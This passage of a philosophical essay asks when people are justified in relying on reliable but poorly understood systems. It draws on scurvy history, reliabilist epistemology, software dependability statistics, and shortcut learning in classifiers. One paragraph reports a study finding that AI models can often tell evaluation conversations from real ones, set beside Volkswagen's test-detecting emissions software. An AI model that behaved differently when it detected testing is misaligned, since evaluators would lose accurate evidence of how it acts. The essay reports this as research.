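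The navy did not know about vitamin C in 1800 or in 1870, but its cure for scurvy worked in 1800. The later cure failed because the navy had changed the fruit and relied on a false theory to decide that the change did not matter. A captain with no theory who insisted on the usual lemons might have been safer.

The navy could have protected its sailors without a correct theory. It could have given the new juice to a few men with scurvy, as Lind had done, and would probably have seen within weeks that it was weaker. But somebody would have thought to run this trial only if he suspected that the kind of fruit or its storage might matter. Even Lind's own experiment had not taught him this. He recommended concentrating the juice by heating it for hours, which destroys much of the vitamin.

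### What automation leaves to people

In these histories people changed a method that worked. People can also face new conditions when a machine breaks down. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Operators therefore have to handle the cases that the designers could not foresee or solve, without the daily practice that would have prepared them.

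Bainbridge gave several reasons why an operator who has to take over from an automated system is likely to do badly. People cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. Skills decline without use, and so does the ability to recall what one knows about a process. An operator who has been controlling a plant by hand knows what it has been doing over the last hour, but one who suddenly takes over has to work this out while the fault is getting worse. She warned that the operators of her time might be relying on skills they had acquired before automation, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

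Later studies support much of Bainbridge's argument, which she did not test experimentally. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation switched off, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they had seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their manual control had held up better than Bainbridge might have feared, but they had lost some of the thinking skills that pilots need most when a fault is unfamiliar.

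In a more recent study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use an AI system that points out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the system, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards.

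The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else, such as the workload, may have changed at the same time. If the system did cause the drop, the doctors probably searched less carefully because they had grown used to help. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma is. Bainbridge's problem is therefore partly one of attention and practice, and explaining the machine to its operators would not solve it.

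### Where a procedure is enough

People can follow a procedure successfully without understanding it if conditions stay the same and mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. The people without the diagram had both advantages, and after a few rounds they operated the panel as efficiently as those who had it. Stable conditions alone can be enough. The Tukanoan women get almost no feedback about cyanide, but they can rely on their method as long as they keep every step and the roots stay much the same. Quick feedback alone may also be enough if the first mistakes are not disastrous.

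Faults are harder to handle than normal operation. A trainer can teach procedures for the faults he expects, and Kieras and Bovair's rote learners handled many of these correctly. An unforeseen fault has no procedure, so the operator has to use what he knows about the parts to work out what still functions. He also needs practice at this kind of reasoning, as Casner's study of pilots showed.

People need some understanding of a method to make substitutions, even when nothing has gone wrong. Someone who replaces lemons with limes, or three nights of soaking with one, has to decide which features of the method matter, and the old method's record of success is not enough to decide this. The same applies to using a method in a new place. The knowledge need not be deep, and not everyone who uses the method needs it. Sailors in the 1860s needed only to drink the juice, and a naval official could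 have protected them without any chemistry if he had known that the type of fruit and the freshness of the juice mattered.

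## Whether reliability is enough for justified belief

The naval surgeons of 1800 believed that lemon juice worked against scurvy because they had used it successfully for years, though none could say why it worked. According to the second premise of the argument against reliance, only understanding gives grounds for expecting success. Their belief would then have been unjustified, but reliabilists reject the premise.

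### Goldman's principle

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, wanted to explain the standards by which people ordinarily call beliefs justified, not to set stricter ones. His basic principle is:

A person's belief in p at time t is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process.

Seeing things close up in good light is a reliable way to form beliefs, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works for the belief to be justified. A woman who recognises her sister in a crowd has no idea how her brain picks out the face, but hardly anyone would call her belief unjustified.

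Goldman also wanted to define justification without using other terms of the same kind, just as a utilitarian can define a right act by the happiness it produces, without using moral terms. His list of terms to avoid includes "has good grounds", a notion the argument against reliance depends on, so he would ask what makes a ground good. If a good ground is one that tends to lead to the truth, the woman has one without understanding how people recognise faces, and the second premise is false.

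Goldman added a further condition for beliefs that people infer from other beliefs. The starting beliefs must be justified too, because even a faultless inference from a wild guess does little to justify its conclusion. A pupil who sees 1.4142136 on his calculator and concludes that this is the square root of 2 assumes that the calculator gives correct answers. If he infers the result partly from that assumption, he needs to be justified in making it. Goldman's theory therefore requires more of the pupil than it first seems to, though he doesn't need to know Heron's method.

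### Norman and Truetemp

The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) that a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief. In his best-known example, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. He has no other evidence of where the President is.

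Goldman's basic principle implies that Norman's belief is justified. BonJour thought this was plainly wrong, because as far as Norman can tell, the belief came from nowhere, and accepting it would be irresponsible. He concluded that a justified believer needs a reason he is aware of. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* discusses BonJour's later version of this objection, in which he asks how something outside a person's awareness could be a reason for that person.

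Keith Lehrer gave a similar example in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon secretly puts a tiny, accurate thermometer in the head of a Mr Truetemp, along with a computer that turns its readings into thoughts such as "It is 104 degrees." Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature are nearly always right, but he has never checked one and has no idea why he has them.

Lehrer's example is about knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out the simplest reliabilist account, in which a person knows something if he believes it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. Truetemp meets all three conditions. Lehrer held that Truetemp still doesn't know the temperature, because he has correct information without knowing that it is correct.

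### What reliabilists can reply

Goldman had already seen that his basic principle needed a restriction. He described a man whose parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that time. The man has excellent reason to trust his parents but goes on believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman agreed that these beliefs are unjustified. He therefore added that a belief is justified only if the believer has no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief if he had used it too. Philosophers call anything that takes away a belief's justification in this way, such as what the man's parents told him, a defeater.

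This restriction easily explains why Samantha, another of BonJour's clairvoyants, is not justified in believing that the President is in New York, since she has strong evidence that he is elsewhere. Norman has no such evidence. Goldman replied in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) that Norman should have thought about his own past. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed earlier hunches turning out to be right. Since he hasn't, he should conclude that he isn't clairvoyant.

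The reply is good if Norman is an adult who has had years to notice any clairvoyant successes. It is weaker if this is his first clairvoyant belief, because he would have no earlier successes to notice even if the power is real. Accepting the reply also means conceding a good deal to BonJour, since it makes Norman's justification depend on what he could work out about his own reliability.

Truetemp is a harder case. If he looked at a thermometer, the reading would match his belief, and he would keep it. If he instead asked himself where the thought had come from, he would probably give it up. Goldman's restriction seems to make the belief unjustified, because Truetemp could have used a process that would have led him to drop it. But it is odd for him to lose his justification because he could have made the second check, which is the worse of the two.

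Ernest Sosa tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. A person has animal knowledge when a reliable ability produces her true belief, as when a small child sees that the door is open. She has reflective knowledge when she also has some grasp of where the belief comes from and why that source is dependable. On this view, Truetemp has animal knowledge at most, and Lehrer was right that he lacks reflective knowledge.

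Others reject BonJour's verdict on Norman. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects that BonJour assumes we can easily separate a believer's own point of view from the psychological processes behind his beliefs. But even if they are right, Norman still has a practical problem, because he would have no reason to prefer this hunch to any other if he had to decide whether to send an urgent letter to New York or to Washington.

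### Truetemp and the thermometer on the wall

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. The comparison fits Truetemp almost literally, since his beliefs reliably indicate the temperature, but it does not cover people who read a thermometer and rely on it.

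Suppose Truetemp's neighbour looks at the thermometer on her wall and comes to believe that it is 104 degrees. She has never learnt why the liquid rises in the tube, but her belief is clearly justified, because the thermometer has agreed with the weather forecast for years and reads low when there is frost on the window.

Truetemp's ignorance of the mechanism therefore can't be what is wrong with his belief, because his neighbour doesn't understand how her thermometer works either. The problem is that he doesn't know whether his past thoughts about the temperature were accurate. If he wrote them down for a month and compared each one with his neighbour's thermometer, he would find that they agreed. He would then have good grounds for believing the next one, even though he still knew nothing about the device in his head. Comparing the thoughts only with one another would not show whether they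 were accurate. Norman could do the same by checking his hunches against a newspaper.

A defender of understanding could answer that the neighbour does understand something, because she knows that someone designed her thermometer to show the temperature. This helps her, but Truetemp's month of comparisons would give him grounds without any such knowledge. The two examples suggest that reliability alone is not enough, but they do not support the premise that only understanding provides grounds.

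### From the believer's mind to the computer

The processes in Goldman's theory take place in the believer's mind. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) adapts the theory to computer simulations, programs that calculate how something such as an epidemic would develop. Simulations take far too many steps for anyone to follow. If scientists had to check every step to justify believing a result, as a mathematician checks a proof, they could justify believing hardly any simulation results.

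Durán and Formanek discuss the objection that better programming would solve the problem of opacity, since people can check and correct the separate modules of a well-built program. They reply that such programming also creates some opacity, because it hides details from users.

Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that a person's belief about the results of a computer simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. This is Goldman's formula with a simulation in place of the cognitive process. But a scientist forms the belief by reading the simulation's output, and she may misread it or apply it to the wrong question. The process that has to be reliable must therefore include how she reads and applies the output.

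Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, together with validation, which checks that the results match the world well enough for the purpose. A program that calculates d = 4.9t² without a mistake passes verification but fails validation if someone uses it to predict how feathers fall. The second source is robustness, meaning that different models give the same result. The third is the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

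Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other represented groups of people connected by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, though the share of people affected was 5 to 10 percent higher in the second. This is some evidence that the timing of the peak does not depend on the details of either model. However, the researchers had given both simulations the same starting conditions, and two models can agree because they share a mistake.

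### Reliability indicators

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to other algorithms, especially in machine learning. By his new definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. He adds that this is a matter of the algorithm's propensity, not merely its past record. People judge whether an algorithm has this propensity by what he calls reliability indicators. He sorts them into three types:

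- technical performance, such as accuracy, low error rates and careful handling of data;
- scientific practice, such as whether the algorithm uses established concepts and theories, and whether experts in the field helped to build it;
- social scrutiny, such as whether other people have debated, tested and repeated its results.

A token is a particular instance of a type, such as one hospital's comparison of an algorithm's predictions with its patients' records. No single token guarantees reliability, and a token that matters for a medical algorithm may be irrelevant to other kinds of algorithm.

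Durán illustrates all three types with BenevolentAI, a system researchers used to look for existing drugs that might help patients with COVID-19. It picked out baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Its search method had already proved effective, which is a token of the first type. It also drew on known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, which is a token of the second. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses, and the debate and further testing that followed are tokens of the third.

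The example also reveals a fault in the new definition, which makes reliability necessary for justification. A belief can be justified even when an unreliable algorithm produced the output. If only one in twenty of the system's suggestions had been any good, researchers could still have tested them all, and they would have been justified in believing in a drug that passed its trials. Similarly, a teacher who squares each of a calculator's answers is justified in accepting those that pass, even if most of its answers are wrong. In 2018, Durán and Formanek had claimed only that reliability is enough for justification. It seems necessary only for people who have nothing to go on except the output.

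### A classifier for criminal faces

Durán contrasts his approach with transparency, which he describes as justifying an output by showing how the algorithm's inner workings led to it. His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police.

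The network scored 0.954 on a common measure called AUC. This means that, given one random photograph from each group, it has about a 95 percent chance of rating the criminal's face as more criminal. (Durán takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95 percent of the photographs correctly, which is a different quantity.) When Wu and Zhang labelled the photographs at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about as good as tossing a coin. The network had therefore found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

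Durán first presents the case as one where transparency justifies believing that a suspect is a criminal, while computational reliabilism shows that the algorithm is unreliable. But he then argues that the network's inner functions cannot justify its output, because they produced it. If so, transparency doesn't justify the belief. At most, it leaves open whether to believe the output, whereas the missing indicators of reliability give people a reason not to. The network used no theory of what crime is or what causes it, and whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and courts as well as on what he has done.

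Durán undervalues transparency here. If an explanation had shown that the network relied on the curve of the mouth, someone could have asked whether the people without convictions had simply been smiling. That possibility would have been a good reason to distrust the network, and Durán acknowledges in a note that explanations might reveal that a network ignores what matters scientifically.

It is also unclear why the lack of a theory should make the network unreliable, if a reliable algorithm is one that is right most of the time. The surgeons of 1800 had no correct theory of scurvy either. If the network had correctly sorted thousands of new photographs from many sources, a reliabilist would have had to call it reliable. The lack of a theory is better seen as evidence that the network would have failed such a test.

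### When a person and a system decide together

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat another indicator as evidence in just this way. They discuss decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, such as a dermatologist judging whether a mole is malignant. The two achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. If L is a measure of error on a set of cases, this means that

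L(together) < min{L(person), L(system)}

For example, if the dermatologist alone misjudges 12 moles in 100 and the system alone misjudges 10, they achieve complementarity by misjudging only 7 together. A patient can treat a history of such results as evidence that the pair is reliable. Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability. A pair can be reliable without it, because nobody can improve on a system that makes no mistakes. Nor does complementarity guarantee reliability. If the dermatologist misjudges 45 moles in 100 and the system 50, they achieve complementarity by misjudging 40 together. Complementarity is also uncommon in practice. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people with AI help often did better than people alone, but on average did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the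 AI.

They also write that reliability provides defeasible reasons for accepting a system's outputs, meaning reasons that further information can cancel. If the dermatologist learns that the manufacturer replaced the software last week, her experience with the old version becomes weaker evidence that the current one is reliable.

This is a significant change from Goldman's basic principle, under which a belief can be justified whether or not the believer has any reasons for it. Norman can't weigh his clairvoyance as a reason, because he doesn't know he has it. But Ferrario and colleagues' formal definition still makes justification depend on reliability alone. If they mean their remark about reasons seriously, the definition should also require the patient to have some evidence that the pair is reliable.

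### Which process has to be reliable

Suppose a skin classifier has classified 95 percent of moles correctly over its whole history. The current version classifies 93 percent correctly, but only 65 percent of those on the soles of the feet. A patient has a mole on her heel, and the classifier labels it harmless. Does her belief that it is harmless come from a process that is right 95, 93 or 65 percent of the time?

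The process that produces a belief can be described more or less generally, and philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the generality problem. Sosa points out that both extremes are useless. If we describe the process so narrowly that it covers only one belief, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process. If we describe it as broadly as "perception", it produces both justified and unjustified beliefs. Rabinowitz (2006) notes in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* that someone who cannot identify the process cannot assess the belief at all.

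*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses a face-recognition system built for uncovered faces, which may misidentify people wearing surgical masks. Durán recommends suspending the judgement that the system is reliable until people take off their masks or the designers adapt the system. This makes reliability depend on the conditions of use, but it doesn't specify which conditions to consider.

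A workable rule is to keep narrowing the description as long as doing so changes the error rate and there are enough tested cases to detect the change. By this rule, the relevant figure for the patient is 65 percent. If the classifier does equally well on left and right feet, the description need not specify which foot it is.

The make-up of the group matters too. Suppose that Wu and Zhang's network flags 90 percent of criminals and 10 percent of other people. In their collection, where about four people in ten were criminals, about 85 percent of those it flags would be criminals. But if the police used it on 10,000 passers-by of whom 100 were criminals, it would flag 90 of them and 990 other people, so only about 8 percent of its accusations would be true. The network works the same way in both cases, but its accusations are likely to be true only in the first.

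Understanding can help people choose the right description. Someone who knows that a system measures the distance between nose and mouth can predict that masks will cause trouble. But people can also discover this by sorting the system's past errors, as long as someone has tested it on masked faces. The generality problem therefore shows that a user learns very little from a single accuracy figure unless she also knows which cases it covers, not that every user must understand the system.

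### Whether users must know the indicators

Goldman did not require believers to know that the processes that form their beliefs are reliable. Durán and Formanek thought this too lenient for science, because it does not explain why scientists test their simulations so carefully. In the two-step account they proposed instead, a scientist can be justified in believing a result solely because a reliable simulation produced it. But if she claims that her way of testing the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons.

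*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on their theory, makes a stronger demand. It holds that people who must act responsibly have to assess a system's trustworthiness themselves rather than simply assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Internalists may well see this as support for their view.

The internalist is largely right about such people, but this shows little about whether they need to understand the system. Durán's terms obscure this. He calls transparency internalist because it justifies an output by what is inside the algorithm, and calls his own view externalist because it relies on evidence from outside the algorithm. In epistemology, internalism is about what the believer can access. A hospital's results from testing an algorithm are outside the algorithm, but a doctor can read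 them. If she has to know those results, she is being held to an internalist standard, but she can meet it without knowing what any part of the network does.

A strict reliabilist can also distinguish having a justified belief from being able to defend it. A child who reads a thermometer correctly may have a justified belief about the temperature without being able to defend it. The doctor needs a justified belief that she can also defend, because her patient may ask why she believes the system.

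A regress remains, because the reliability of one system can depend on the reliability of another. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation that starts from random positions. If the program that is supposed to produce random numbers doesn't, the simulation's results are worthless, so the scientist needs that program to be reliable too. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where such a chain ends. But someone who understands the system has a similar problem, because she depends on her memory and reasoning and cannot check them without using them.

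### One grave decision

Paul Humphreys, the philosopher who introduced the notion of essential opacity, objected that being right most of the time may not be enough. Suppose a face-recognition system almost always identifies the right suspect but once misidentifies an innocent person as the suspect. That error barely changes the system's accuracy, but Humphreys held that a single error can be serious enough for people to stop regarding the system as reliable.

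Durán replies that this depends on the cause. If the error doesn't recur when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck. If it does recur, the fault is probably systematic, and people should look for better indicators or restrict the system's use. Sometimes an indicator was missing. He describes a patient whom an algorithm called NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug misuse because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. A doctor who checked her history could have found the mistake.

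These replies help people decide whether to keep regarding a system as reliable after discovering an error, but they are less helpful to someone who has to act on an output now. A better reply is that a justified belief may not be enough to justify an action, since people need to be surer of an output when a mistake would do more harm. If the police use a match only to decide whose alibi to check first, a mistake may waste an afternoon. If a court convicts on the match alone, a mistake may send an innocent person to prison for years. The belief that the match is correct can be equally well justified in both cases, but the court needs much more than that to convict. Durán notes that forensic experts can often use DNA evidence to catch such mistakes, and that the danger grows when they have no DNA evidence.

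Humphreys still has a good point about averages, because a single grave error may be the first sign of a kind of case in which the system always fails. In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket began to break up about 37 seconds after launch and then destroyed itself. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4 and stored the rocket's horizontal velocity in a form that could not hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 4 had never exceeded this limit, but Ariane 5 flew differently and did. The software's excellent record was therefore evidence only about Ariane 4's flights, and nobody could sensibly launch another Ariane 5 to see whether the error was bad luck.

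### What the believer still needs

People don't need to understand why a source works to be justified in believing what it indicates. Truetemp's neighbour, for example, can be justified in believing her thermometer without understanding why it works.

But most people who rely on instruments and algorithms need both a reliable source and some evidence that it is reliable for the kind of case they face. That evidence can come from their own checks or someone else's, and they have to take new evidence against the source seriously. Norman has a reliable source but no such evidence. A person can also have evidence that an unreliable source is reliable, like the owner of the broken calculator who had only ever used it to find the square root of 2.

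## What a record of success can and cannot show

People who do not understand a system usually rely on it because it has worked before. Even a thousand correct answers support only a limited conclusion, though it is natural to stop worrying after that many. A short calculation shows how limited the conclusion is.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose each use of a system has the same chance r of failing, whatever happened in earlier uses. The chance that the system gets through n uses without failing is then (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 percent, it has a 90 percent chance of getting through 10 uses but only a 5 percent chance of getting through 299. Someone who has seen 299 uses without a failure can therefore reject a failure rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

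Statisticians usually count anything below 5 percent as rare. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that still fits the record:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If one failure occurs during a test, the tester can still rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, but needs 473 uses instead of 299.

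The calculation assumes that the tester did not choose the system for its record. If a buyer tests 100 systems that each fail an average of 3 times in 1,000 uses, about five of them will complete 1,000 uses without a failure. If he buys one of those five, it will have a perfect record but be no more reliable than the other 95.

### How long a record the stakes require

Whether 0.3 percent is low enough depends on what a failure costs. By the earlier threshold for acting on an output, if a right result gains b and a wrong one costs L, relying on the system pays on average only when its failure rate is below

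b / (b + L)

If b is 1 and L is 99, the failure rate must be below 1 percent, which takes 299 clean uses to show. The number of uses grows roughly in step with the possible loss:

| Loss from a wrong result, if a right one gains 1 | Failure rate must be below | Clean uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 29 |
| 99 | 1% | 299 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

These numbers are cautious because they guard against a lucky record. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula that supports a less demanding standard. If someone starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely and then sees n successes in n trials, she should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 99 clean uses, her chance of a failure next time is 1 in 101, just under 1 percent. She could start relying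 on the system at that point if she cares only about the average result. The larger number is better if she needs to be confident that the record wasn't just luck.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula to software companies that point to their past successes. If a way of writing software has produced ten reliable programs out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next program will be unreliable.

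### One failure in a billion hours

The safety requirement that engineers quote most often for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

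Nobody can show by testing that a new flight computer meets this requirement. If we count each hour as one use, the 3/n rule calls for 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again, so she would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of running for a billion more.

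Testers can save time by running many copies of a system at once, but not enough to make testing practical when failures are very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, and 114 years to see a failure among 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can seldom afford more than ten copies.

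Programmers can also correct each fault as it appears, but progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often tend to turn up first. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. The average had increased less than fourfold, while the total running time had increased nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

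Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will hardly ever fail together. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers could run the versions for a century and probably see no joint failure, even if joint failures were a thousand times more common than independence implies. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input on which one version fails is probably a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

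It may still be possible to demonstrate very low failure rates in some cases. A flight computer is hard to test because it handles ten or more inputs a second, any of which could lead to a failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day could be shown to meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing, if testers could run and check ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. The doubt is now whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

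Some products turn out to be extremely reliable. American telephone exchanges reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learn that a product is this reliable from years of use across many copies, so the first passengers on a new aircraft board before that evidence exists.

### When later cases differ from the tested ones

So far we have assumed that later cases resemble the tested ones, that the system stays the same, that someone notices its errors, and that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. If any of these assumptions is false, even a long and spotless record may be misleading.

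In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One program learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them.

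A program that followed this rule would have predicted well in any test on the hospitals' records. It would have started to fail when doctors acted on its advice, because asthmatics sent home would no longer have received the care that made the rule true. More testing on the same records could only have strengthened the doctors' confidence in the program.

Image classifiers have relied on irrelevant cues too, as when the one mentioned earlier used snow to identify wolves. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses very accurately in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier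 labelled the car a horse. A second network used the padding at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. Neither fault lowered the scores, because the test pictures contained the same cues as the training pictures.

Such failures have continued. In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks that could tell from a knee X-ray, somewhat better than chance, whether a person drank beer. Knees contain no such information, so the networks had presumably picked up differences between clinics or X-ray machines. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a network that used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate, to within about 10 percent, how much matter a simulated universe contained. It failed on galaxies from a rival set of simulations, and a network trained on the rival set failed on the first. Because both networks were opaque, nobody could easily tell what each had learned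 that applied only to the simulations it was trained on.

A simple calculation shows how much such a cue can matter. Suppose that a classifier is right in 95 percent of cases where its cue holds and in 60 percent of those where the cue fails. If the cue fails in a share q of all cases, the overall accuracy in percent is

95(1 − q) + 60q = 95 − 35q

If the cue fails in 10 percent of cases, accuracy is 91.5 percent. If the same classifier is used where the cue fails in half of cases, accuracy drops to 77.5 percent. A user who needs 90 percent accuracy can rely on it only while the cue fails in fewer than one case in seven. She can't work out that limit from the 91.5 percent alone. Someone must first suspect that there are two kinds of case, those where the cue works and those where it fails, and then test each kind separately.

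### When the system changes

A doctor enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic system, and it suggests one disease. Later she enters the same symptoms for another patient, and the system suggests a different disease because the manufacturer has updated it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) calls her difficulty update opacity. It arises when even experts cannot say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

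She cannot assume that the newer answer is better. Adding data to a model's training can make it less accurate, and training it on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Strictly speaking, her count of clean uses starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that a bad software repair can leave a program much worse than before. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time without a failure.

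Keeping the old version is not safe either, because the world changes. Hatherley imagines a hospital whose neighbourhood grows richer, so its patients arrive with different illnesses. In another of Hatherley's examples, a celebrity falls ill with a rare disease, and many more people come in to ask whether they have it.

An update can cause trouble even when it makes a system more accurate. Suppose the old version got 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930 right, but the new one fails in 45 of the 900 cases the old one handled correctly. The doctor has learned from experience to rely on the system in cases like those 45, where it now fails. Hatherley cites research in which people and systems working together did much worse just after an update, and recovered only as people learned how the new version behaved.

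Hatherley concludes that retesting the system does not solve the problem, because what matters is how well the doctor and the system do together. This is a good objection to checking only the new version's overall accuracy. It is weaker if the hospital runs both versions on the same 1,000 cases and shows its doctors the 45 where the new one does worse. The list would not explain why the answers had changed, but the doctors would know where to be careful.

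### When errors go unnoticed

A record is clean if nobody has seen an error, which is a weaker condition than there having been none. If people notice only a fraction d of the errors, the bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about

3 / (dn)

After 1,000 apparently clean uses, a system whose users notice one error in ten could still be failing 3 percent of the time.

From 1999, the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system with faults that could show false shortfalls in a branch's accounts. The Post Office assumed the figures were correct and prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches. It treated the system's errors as evidence of theft, so they did not count against the system.

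A system may also work properly only while someone is testing it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that the best AI model it studied told test conversations from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it.

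### A gauge cannot certify itself

The Post Office checked its branches against Horizon's figures when it should also have been checking the figures. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a purer case of this mistake in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver named Roxanne believes her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right that time. After doing this for weeks, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

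Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but it is hard for a reliabilist to say where she went wrong. If the gauge is reliable, so is the process that gives her beliefs about the tank. She can see what the gauge reads, and generalising from many cases is usually sound. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping, and Vogel used it as an objection to reliabilism.

Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the same problem arises for any other theory that allows people to gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. For example, someone could look at a table, conclude from its appearance that it is red, and then count this as evidence that her colour vision is reliable.

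A reliabilist can reply that Roxanne's procedure would lead her to approve any gauge. If the needle were stuck at "full", she would record the same unbroken run of successes. Checking a gauge against itself is therefore an unreliable way to learn whether it is accurate, even when it is. In the formula above, d is zero because none of her checks could have revealed an error, so a thousand of them put no limit on the failure rate. This explains why her conclusion is unjustified, but the reliabilist must still say that she was justified in every belief she used to reach it.

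To test the gauge, Roxanne needs a second source, such as the number of litres the pump records when she fills the tank. The pump may also be inaccurate, but it is unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time. A second source that shares the first one's errors is much less useful, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs.

### How astronomers check what they cannot see

Astronomers cannot travel to a black hole to check a picture of it. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but they pick up so little of the signal that many very different images fit the same data. A program has to fill the gaps, and its assumptions might create a feature that isn't there.

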